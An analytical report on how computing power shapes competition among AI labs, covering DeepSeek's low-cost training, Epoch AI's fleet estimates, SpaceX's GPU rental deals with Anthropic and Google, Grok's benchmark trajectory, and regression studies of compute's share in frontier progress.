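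Records of how people use a product are harder to buy. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Rivals can't download those records, but a lab needs customers to produce them and chips to serve those customers. This kind of data helps a popular lab compete with one that has more chips but few users. It does little for a lab that is short of both.

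### DeepSeek, 2024–25

The best-known test of this case came from DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. To save compute and memory, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format and compressed the data that the model keeps about earlier text.

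DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The GPU-hour total is believable, because it implies that the chips worked at about 17% of their 8-bit peak. That estimate uses the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, which puts pretraining at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, though Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours.

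On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, which added reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a trial version trained without any human-written examples of reasoning, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. R1 itself roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's first release, although OpenAI had kept o1's method secret. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion.

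Critics replied that $5.6 million was the price of one run. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. That sum isn't directly comparable with the rent for a single run, since the servers last for years and do other work, but it shows that DeepSeek was not a tiny operation.

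Estimates of American training costs had also been too high. Anthropic said in a note, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On those figures, V3's final run was several times cheaper than a leading American model's, whereas many people had imagined it was a hundred times cheaper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost the existing trend would have predicted.

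DeepSeek's methods spread quickly. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on V3's, and in September 2025 DeepSeek published further details of R1 in *Nature*, including the $294,000 cost of the additional training that turned V3 into R1. But demand for chips kept growing, and Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July 2025. Chinese models still trailed on the ECI. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model still had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to fix this by using more.

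## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Both cases depend on how much compute each lab has, which labs rarely disclose. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of the five American labs was using in December 2025, including both owned and rented chips.

| Lab | H100e in use (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
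| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI itself |

SpaceXAI probably had the least compute of the labs compared, with about a third of OpenAI's. That same month, Musk predicted that it would have more than everyone else combined within five years. SpaceXAI may have had as much as Meta's lab, but the top of its interval is below the bottom of Anthropic's. It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had the most, because DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's.

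### How Epoch AI made the estimates

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity year by year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate of OpenAI's computing power on the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely to mean IT power. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a lag of up to two quarters. The mix matters because a GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53 H100e but needs only 2,090 watts of IT power, compared with 1,453 for an H100. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental prices of the time, and got 1.64 million H100e.

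Anthropic's figure has a weaker basis, a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Roughly half of that power went to Trainium2, a chip Amazon designed, which delivers less compute per megawatt than the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. With the median inputs, the calculation is:

1,380 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

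Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, though Anthropic's chips may be cheaper and much of its growth may have come late in the year. But one Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic already held about 470,000 H100e.

The difficulty for DeepMind and Meta's lab is that they have to share their parent companies' chips with other parts of the business. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about five million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and Meta's at 2.3 million. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations. Google could therefore give DeepMind far more compute than any other lab has without buying another chip, but it would have to take that compute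 from paying customers or its own profitable products.

SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because almost all its chips were at the two Colossus sites, which held about 550,000 H100e.

Whether to count the compute a cloud company uses to run a lab's model for customers is also debatable. Epoch AI counts it for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which didn't pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, enough to put OpenAI more clearly ahead of DeepMind.

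### Most labs use other companies' chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, though even xAI shared ownership of some data centres with outside investors. OpenAI rented about three times as much compute as xAI had, and Anthropic rented about twice as much.

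Renting didn't stop them from growing quickly either. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's fleet quadrupled and Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold, from about 209,000 H100e. They had room to grow because frontier labs use only part of the world's chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were running, if installation takes three months. The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of those 16 million. The rest probably went to smaller labs, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses. A lab with enough money could outbid the other users for those chips.

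That option may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years they use about 80% of the total. After that, a lab could grow faster than chip production only by taking chips from a rival, so owning chips would be worth more than it is now.

### Capacity in 2026

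OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending has risen even faster. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter at $9.9 billion, up 77% from the second and more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. As of May, some forecasters expected each of the two labs to have five to six gigawatts of compute by the end of the year.

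SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). It expects to pass two gigawatts by December, but even then it would probably own less than half of what the forecasters expected OpenAI or Anthropic to use. Anthropic's total also includes some of SpaceX's chips, because Anthropic rents them.

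The order could change in 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and SpaceX could match that if it gets the 15 gigawatts of power and cooling it hopes for and fills the sites with chips. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's capital spending across all its businesses was $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that analysts expected about $70 billion for the year and $197 billion in 2028.

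### SpaceX's rental contracts

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting a large part of its fleet to Anthropic, a competitor. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of its prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. In return, Anthropic got the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II, along with processors, storage and networking. After the first three months, either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

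In June, Google also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related hardware, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could withdraw if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September. Particle News (2026) reports that after 31 December either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and that Google calls it a short-term bridge to meet demand for its business AI products.

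The third customer is Reflection AI, an Nvidia-backed start-up that develops open models. It pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 to use GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip, in Colossus II, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

| Customer | Monthly fee | GPUs | Per GPU-month | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms of May 2026) | $1.25 billion | about 325,000 | $3,850 | $5.27 |
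| Google | $920 million | about 110,000 | $8,360 | $11.46 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | not disclosed | unknown | unknown |

At Google's price, Reflection's fee would pay for about 18,000 GPUs.

Google pays 2.2 times as much per GPU as Anthropic, probably mainly because it gets better ones. Colossus 1, all of which Anthropic rents, contains a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). If Google's GPUs are all Blackwells, at 2.53 H100e each, it pays about $3,310 per H100e-month. Anthropic would pay the same rate if about a tenth of its GPUs were Blackwells. The real share is probably higher, because Anthropic also rents part of the newer Colossus II. If a third of its GPUs were Blackwells, Anthropic would pay about $2,550 per H100e-month, 23% less than Google.

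A discount of that size would be unsurprising, because Anthropic took three times as many GPUs and signed a month earlier, in a year when rental prices had already risen by about 30%. The fees also cover other hardware, and the two packages may differ.

On these assumptions, Anthropic pays about $3.50 per H100e-hour and Google pays $4.50, both well above the roughly $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024.

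The three contracts would bring in about $80 billion over their full terms. But SiliconANGLE reports that SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter. This is presumably because the customers can cancel.

Anthropic has since rented much more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's deals with SpaceX between May and October give it access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. By November the two companies had two agreements, costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that notice can begin in January 2027 on one and in March 2027 on the other.

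These contracts leave SpaceXAI with much less compute than SpaceX's total suggests. Based on Epoch AI's power figures for each chip, the original Anthropic contract and the Google contract take up 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts, about half of what SpaceX had in mid-2026. If everything else were Blackwells and Reflection had 18,000 of them, SpaceXAI would have had 0.7 to 0.8 million H100e left once SpaceX had delivered Google's share, compared with the 0.62 million it was using in December 2025. This estimate is rough because SpaceX doesn't specify whether its gigawatts are IT power, but it suggests most of the growth in the first half of 2026 went to customers.

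### What an owner can do that a renter can't

When chips are scarce, their owners can serve themselves first. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. They may also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. But all three have invested in Anthropic and use its models. Anthropic has also committed to pay them at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A supplier that kept the chips for itself would put some of that income at risk.

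Owning can also be cheaper. A draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of building Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX later removed the figure and now tells investors only that its construction costs are "considerably lower". But construction is a small part of the total cost. At $2.7 million per megawatt, all 1.4 gigawatts would have cost $3.8 billion to build, less than 25% of what SpaceX's AI business invested in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Most of the money goes on chips, which SpaceX buys from Nvidia, as other labs do.

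The price of compute seems to depend more on the length of the commitment than on who owns the chips. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year ones. Its compute costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, and it gave the short-term purchases as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. A renter can avoid this premium by signing a multi-year contract, but then it takes on much of an owner's risk. By November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

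A lab that rents chips needs far less money at the start than one that buys them. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while SpaceX's AI business invested $23.6 billion. Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The suppliers have to finance that capacity. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still fall through, because one side has a right to terminate or the supplier still needs financing, facilities or permits.

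Anthropic evidently wants more control over the hardware it uses. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is leasing chips in dedicated data centres that partners will finance and run. If this works, Anthropic will have much of an owner's control without buying the hardware.

### Taking the chips back

SpaceX tells investors that the Anthropic contract lets it reallocate the capacity to its own projects if necessary. This is a serious risk for Anthropic, whose short-term compute accounted for half of its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter. If that compute cost twice as much per unit as the rest, it would have been about a third of the capacity. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX's largest customer, listed in its accounts as "Customer B", also paid about $5.0 billion that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic.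 Replacing that much compute in 90 days would be very hard during a shortage.

But SpaceX needs the money. Customer B provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* gives the second-quarter share as 19.5%. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.8 billion in the third quarter. Without Customer B's payments, it would have made an operating loss of about $2.2 billion if its costs had stayed the same, and would have had less to spend on the chips it is buying for 2027.

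The right to cancel is also a risk for SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity before any other, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. SpaceX's rental business depends on the shortage of AI infrastructure continuing (Fortune, 2026). Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centres. If he is right, some of Anthropic's replacement capacity will arrive late, and it will have to rent from SpaceX for longer.

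SpaceX therefore has the most power over Anthropic when chips are scarce, which is also when it can charge the most for them. The rent is $3.1 billion a month, so SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year by taking the chips back for Grok, unless it rented some of them to another company.

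## What SpaceXAI has achieved with its computing power

SpaceXAI is the closest thing to a test of whether more computing power lets a lab overtake its rivals. Musk has bet on hardware more openly than the head of any other lab, and his company had one of the world's largest clusters running little more than a year after the company was founded. Its models took first place in independent rankings twice in 2025, but it has since fallen well behind. On 23 November 2026 its latest full release, Grok 4.7, scored 35 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

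### Grok 3 and Grok 4

The company, then called xAI, trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 by 17 February 2025, when Grok 3 came out and no other AI data centre was as large. xAI didn't disclose the training compute, but 90 days of 16-bit pretraining on 100,000 H100e, as in the earlier example, would come to about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. An early version of Grok 3 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, ahead of the best models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

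Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Its base model had about three trillion parameters, the same as Grok 3's, going by figures in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. xAI put much of the extra compute into reinforcement learning, and the total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP was still the largest known to Epoch AI a year later. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index. It scored 73, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 and DeepSeek's R1 at 68. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it a month later. OpenAI never lost the lead on the ECI.

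Grok 4 is the best evidence from SpaceXAI that more computing power helps a lab overtake its rivals. The lab was only two years old and would have struggled to reach the top without so many chips. But the largest known training run gave it a lead of only three points on one index, and that lead lasted a month.

The timing also partly fits the argument. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, passed Colossus 1 in June 2025 with 300,000 H100e. Colossus 2 reached 560,000 in April 2026, when New Carlisle already had 690,000. Grok therefore did best around the time SpaceXAI had the largest site, and slipped as other labs' sites outgrew SpaceXAI's. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to become the largest in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100e. Grok was not back in front in the autumn, but by then SpaceXAI was sharing the site with Anthropic.

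### Grok 4.5 to the Grok 4.8 beta

In the first half of 2026 SpaceXAI relied on a model much smaller than Grok 4. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that the model handling Grok's traffic on X in June had 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth of Grok 4's total. Artificial Analysis's *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) shows that Grok 4.3, released in April, scored 53 on the version of the index then in use, just above Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6.

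Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, had 1.5 trillion parameters and some extra training on data from the coding tool Cursor. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 54, which was 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 and ahead of every open-weight model (*SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). It held that lead for eight days, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July with a score of 57 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

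SpaceXAI responded on 12 August by releasing Grok 4.6. The company had trained it for longer, using AI-written reasoning data as well as engineering data, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It scored 61, seven points above Grok 4.5's launch score, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as a return to the frontier. Five of those points came from improvements to the model, and the other two came from a grading change a few days earlier that had raised all models' scores slightly.

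| Model | Release | Parameters | Score | Best other American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 3 trillion | 73 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 | DeepSeek R1, 68 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | undisclosed | 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Kimi K3, just below Grok |
| Grok 4.7 | by late October 2026 | 2.1 trillion (planned) | 35 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |

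The scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the index changed. The Grok 4.7 scores are from 30 October, and the others are from each model's release.

Grok went from two points behind the leader in August to 24 points behind in October, partly because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of its tests with harder ones, on which Grok 4.6 scores only 31. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* lists 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and 17% on the newer version 4.1. Several leading models had similar scores on the older version in August, so it no longer separated them well, and the near tie on the old index may have hidden a real gap. Rivals also released stronger models in the autumn, and Fable 5.2 had widened the gap to 30 points by 23 November.

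Grok had also lost its price advantage. In July and August it was among the cheapest models near the frontier. Artificial Analysis found that by 4 November, running Grok 4.7 at its highest setting cost $7.77 per task on the index. That was twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro and six times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55.

Kimi also leads Grok on other tests. GDPval-AA rates models on realistic office work with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Grok 4.6 has 1661, while Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. Under the standard Elo formula, Kimi's work would win about three comparisons in four, although this compares an August model with an October one. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of 60 software engineering tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Grok 4.7 came below a Meta model with 12.8%, while Claude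 Sonnet 5.5 led with 50.6%.

Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining by 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Musk said that its scores were improving but that he wasn't impressed by its current state. Several versions were still in beta testing in early December, and none had a published score on the index.

### Musk's forecasts and the wait for Grok 5

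Musk has been fairly accurate about models he already had. In July he called Grok 4.5 "roughly comparable" with Claude Opus 4.7 (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*). This was close to the independent result, which put Grok 4.5 two points below Opus 4.8. On 10 November, when someone asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece.

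His forecasts have been less reliable. In June he planned to release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, but by early December SpaceXAI had made only three full releases. In July he said that a model with about two trillion parameters might surpass Kimi. At the end of that month he named the 2.1-trillion-parameter model Grok 4.7 and expected it a few weeks after Grok 4.6, according to Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*. Grok 4.6 narrowly beat Kimi K3, but Moonshot's next model beat Grok 4.7 by 11 points.

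Grok 5 has slipped by more than a year. Musk first promised it for the end of 2025. In November 2025 he announced that it would have six trillion parameters, with release planned for the first quarter of 2026. 新智元 reports that in April 2026 he said Colossus 2 was training models of six and ten trillion parameters, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. On 10 November he thought that Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5 but might need another two or three months, which would mean a release in January or February 2027.

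### Why Grok is behind

SpaceXAI's largest site makes its total fleet look bigger than it is. The company had the least compute of the five big American labs in December 2025 and the lowest score of the five in November 2026, with Meta next at 50. That ranking is consistent with the argument that more compute produces better models, and a small fleet can explain why Grok trails OpenAI. But it can't explain why Grok also trails Kimi, since Moonshot scored 46 with much less compute. Alibaba, also with much less compute, scored 43.

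SpaceX also rents much of its capacity to other companies. Saleem, in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*, points out that the mix of chips in Colossus 1 makes it less attractive for training new models. Giving up that site may have done Grok little harm. But SpaceX also rents out part of Colossus 2, and Saleem asks whether it is slowly abandoning its own model. Although SpaceX believes compute decides the race, the contracts suggest that it expected a larger immediate return from renting out chips than from using them for Grok. The rent pays for more chips, so the contracts could still help Grok later.

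Poor use of the chips could matter more than their number. Saleem reports that xAI used 11% of the FLOPs available at Colossus 1. If this refers to utilisation during training, it is below the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. A lab with 30% utilisation would get 2.7 times as much training from the same chips. At 11% utilisation, the 620,000 H100e that SpaceXAI was using in December 2025 would have done as much work as about 230,000 at 30%.

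The company has tried to fix its software. According to 新智元, it spent six to eight months rewriting its training, reinforcement learning and inference systems from scratch in C and C++, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink and Starship. Musk gave the rewrite as one reason for Grok 4.8's delay. If software is the main problem, more chips can still give a lab an advantage, but only once it can use them well. In that case, Grok should improve markedly on the new systems even without more hardware.

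The effect of staff turnover is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reports that in 2025 SemiAnalysis found strong researchers at xAI but high turnover, which it linked to 12-hour days and seven-day weeks. Musk's theory implies that turnover shouldn't matter for long, because people carry ideas between labs. If departures have held Grok back for a year or more, some of what makes a lab good doesn't spread that easily, and A (algorithmic efficiency) can differ between labs for longer than he assumes.

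SemiAnalysis also considered Grok 4 weak at coding. To address this, SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor for $60 billion in shares, about two and a half times what its AI business invested in the first half of 2026. The price covered a popular product, its revenue and its staff as well as data. Although SpaceX has argued harder than any other company for the importance of hardware, it made one of its largest AI purchases to get something other than chips.

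Grok's coding did improve. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5, running in SpaceXAI's own coding tool, scored 76 on the Coding Agent Index, the same as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tool. But SpaceXAI had also tripled the size of the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from Cursor's data. Grok 4.7's low ranking in Surge AI's test suggests that the data hasn't solved the problem.

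SpaceXAI's record alone can't show whether more computing power lets a lab overtake its rivals. Within a year, the company changed the size of its models, their data, its software and its owner, and there is no otherwise identical lab with fewer chips to compare it with. Its fleet has also never been the largest, so Grok's results can't disprove the claim that the lab with the most computing power will win. They are better evidence against the weaker claim that having many more chips than Moonshot is enough to stay ahead of it.

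### Grok 5 as a test

Grok 5 could be a better test, because its training run may be much larger than anyone else's. Half of Colossus 2's expected capacity, or 550,000 H100e, could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, and twice that in 8-bit. The highest estimate for any existing model is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. SpaceXAI hasn't published Grok 5's final size or training compute. Without at least a credible estimate of the compute, it will be hard to tell whether scale explains Grok 5's scores.

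Grok 5 would be clear evidence that compute can put a lab ahead if it ranked first on both the ECI and the Intelligence Index and led the ECI by at least five points, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. It would also need to stay first for six months, and still lead after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released their next major model. A few weeks in first place would only match what Grok 4 did in 2025. Musk thinks one lab can be ahead of another in ideas for about six months, so a longer lead would be hard to explain by a technique that rivals hadn't yet copied.

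The lead should also hold across different kinds of task. Musk plans to train Grok 5 on all the data that SpaceX has produced in 25 years, so if it pulled ahead only on engineering tasks, that private data would be a more likely explanation than computing power. Better recall of facts wouldn't prove much either, since larger models generally know more. When SpaceXAI tripled the model's size for Grok 4.5, accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 35% to 52%, although the hallucination rate also rose, from 25% to 54%. Accuracy on the current version of that test makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, so an increase from Grok 4.6's 46% to 70% would add only 2.4 points to the index.

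The case against more computing power letting a lab overtake its rivals would be strongest if Grok 5 used the largest training run on record and still trailed a rival's model trained with less compute. The evidence would be especially strong if Grok 5 scored below the best Chinese model of the time, provided that SpaceXAI had finished its software rewrite and the new systems worked well. The argument for compute could still hold if Grok 5 came a close second, particularly to a model from a lab with a larger total fleet.

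A further delay to Grok 5 would make any result harder to interpret, because the model would be more likely to compete with models trained at sites just as large as Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, to reach about a million H100e each by November 2026, close to its forecast for Colossus 2.

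## How much of frontier progress comes from larger training runs

SpaceXAI changed other things besides compute between models, so its record doesn't show how much compute contributed. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of compute across the whole field by comparing hundreds of finished models, training small ones under controlled conditions and, since November 2026, studying the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic used to keep private. Some attribute almost all frontier progress to compute, while others attribute less than half to it.

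### A regression on 809 models

The strongest evidence for compute comes from three researchers at MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using this equation:

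ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of that score, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain.

On the right, β₀ is a constant and C is training compute, counted as six operations per parameter per token. β is the effect of using ten times the compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The term δ has one value for each of three release periods and rises as the whole field adopts better methods. The term ν has one value for each developer and captures whatever that developer does better than others with equal compute, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the remainder for each model.

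Dividing δ, ν or ε by β converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute:

M = 10^(term / β)

For the last period, δ is 0.692, so M is 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or about 7.5. A lab in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a lab in late 2024 to reach the same score.

Developers differ by more than that. Microsoft used its compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as they were. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but one standard error is a factor of 7.5 in either direction, so the regression isn't precise enough to show that OpenAI was more efficient than DeepSeek. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

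To measure progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues took the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. They attributed 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. Those are shares of a level, and they depend on where one starts counting compute. The change between the two models is easier to interpret:

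| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (a score of 30.2% rising to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

By these figures, compute alone would have produced a larger gain than the actual one. Better methods added to the gain, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively than OpenAI's other models did, which reduced it.

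The 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, developers explain 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. Methods also matter much more for models trained with little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and secret sauce contributing about equally. Part of that reduction may come from distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count a good teacher model as secret sauce and exclude the teacher's compute from the student model's total.

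### Methods that work better at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments changed one thing at a time, whereas a regression has to infer efficiency from models that differ in many ways at once.

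The researchers replaced modern components of a small Transformer, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word order, with older ones and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the modern components gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold. Improvements partly overlap, so a lab can't multiply published gains together to get the total.

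The next experiment compared LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because its loss falls more steeply. If the loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−γ) for the new one, the new method's advantage is:

f(C) = (a / b)^(1/γ) × C^(1 − α/γ)

When the two exponents are equal, f is the same at every scale. When γ is larger than α, f keeps growing with compute.

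Gundlach and colleagues found another gain of this kind in the balance between model size and the amount of training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and others had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice was only slightly inefficient in small runs, but became more inefficient as runs grew.

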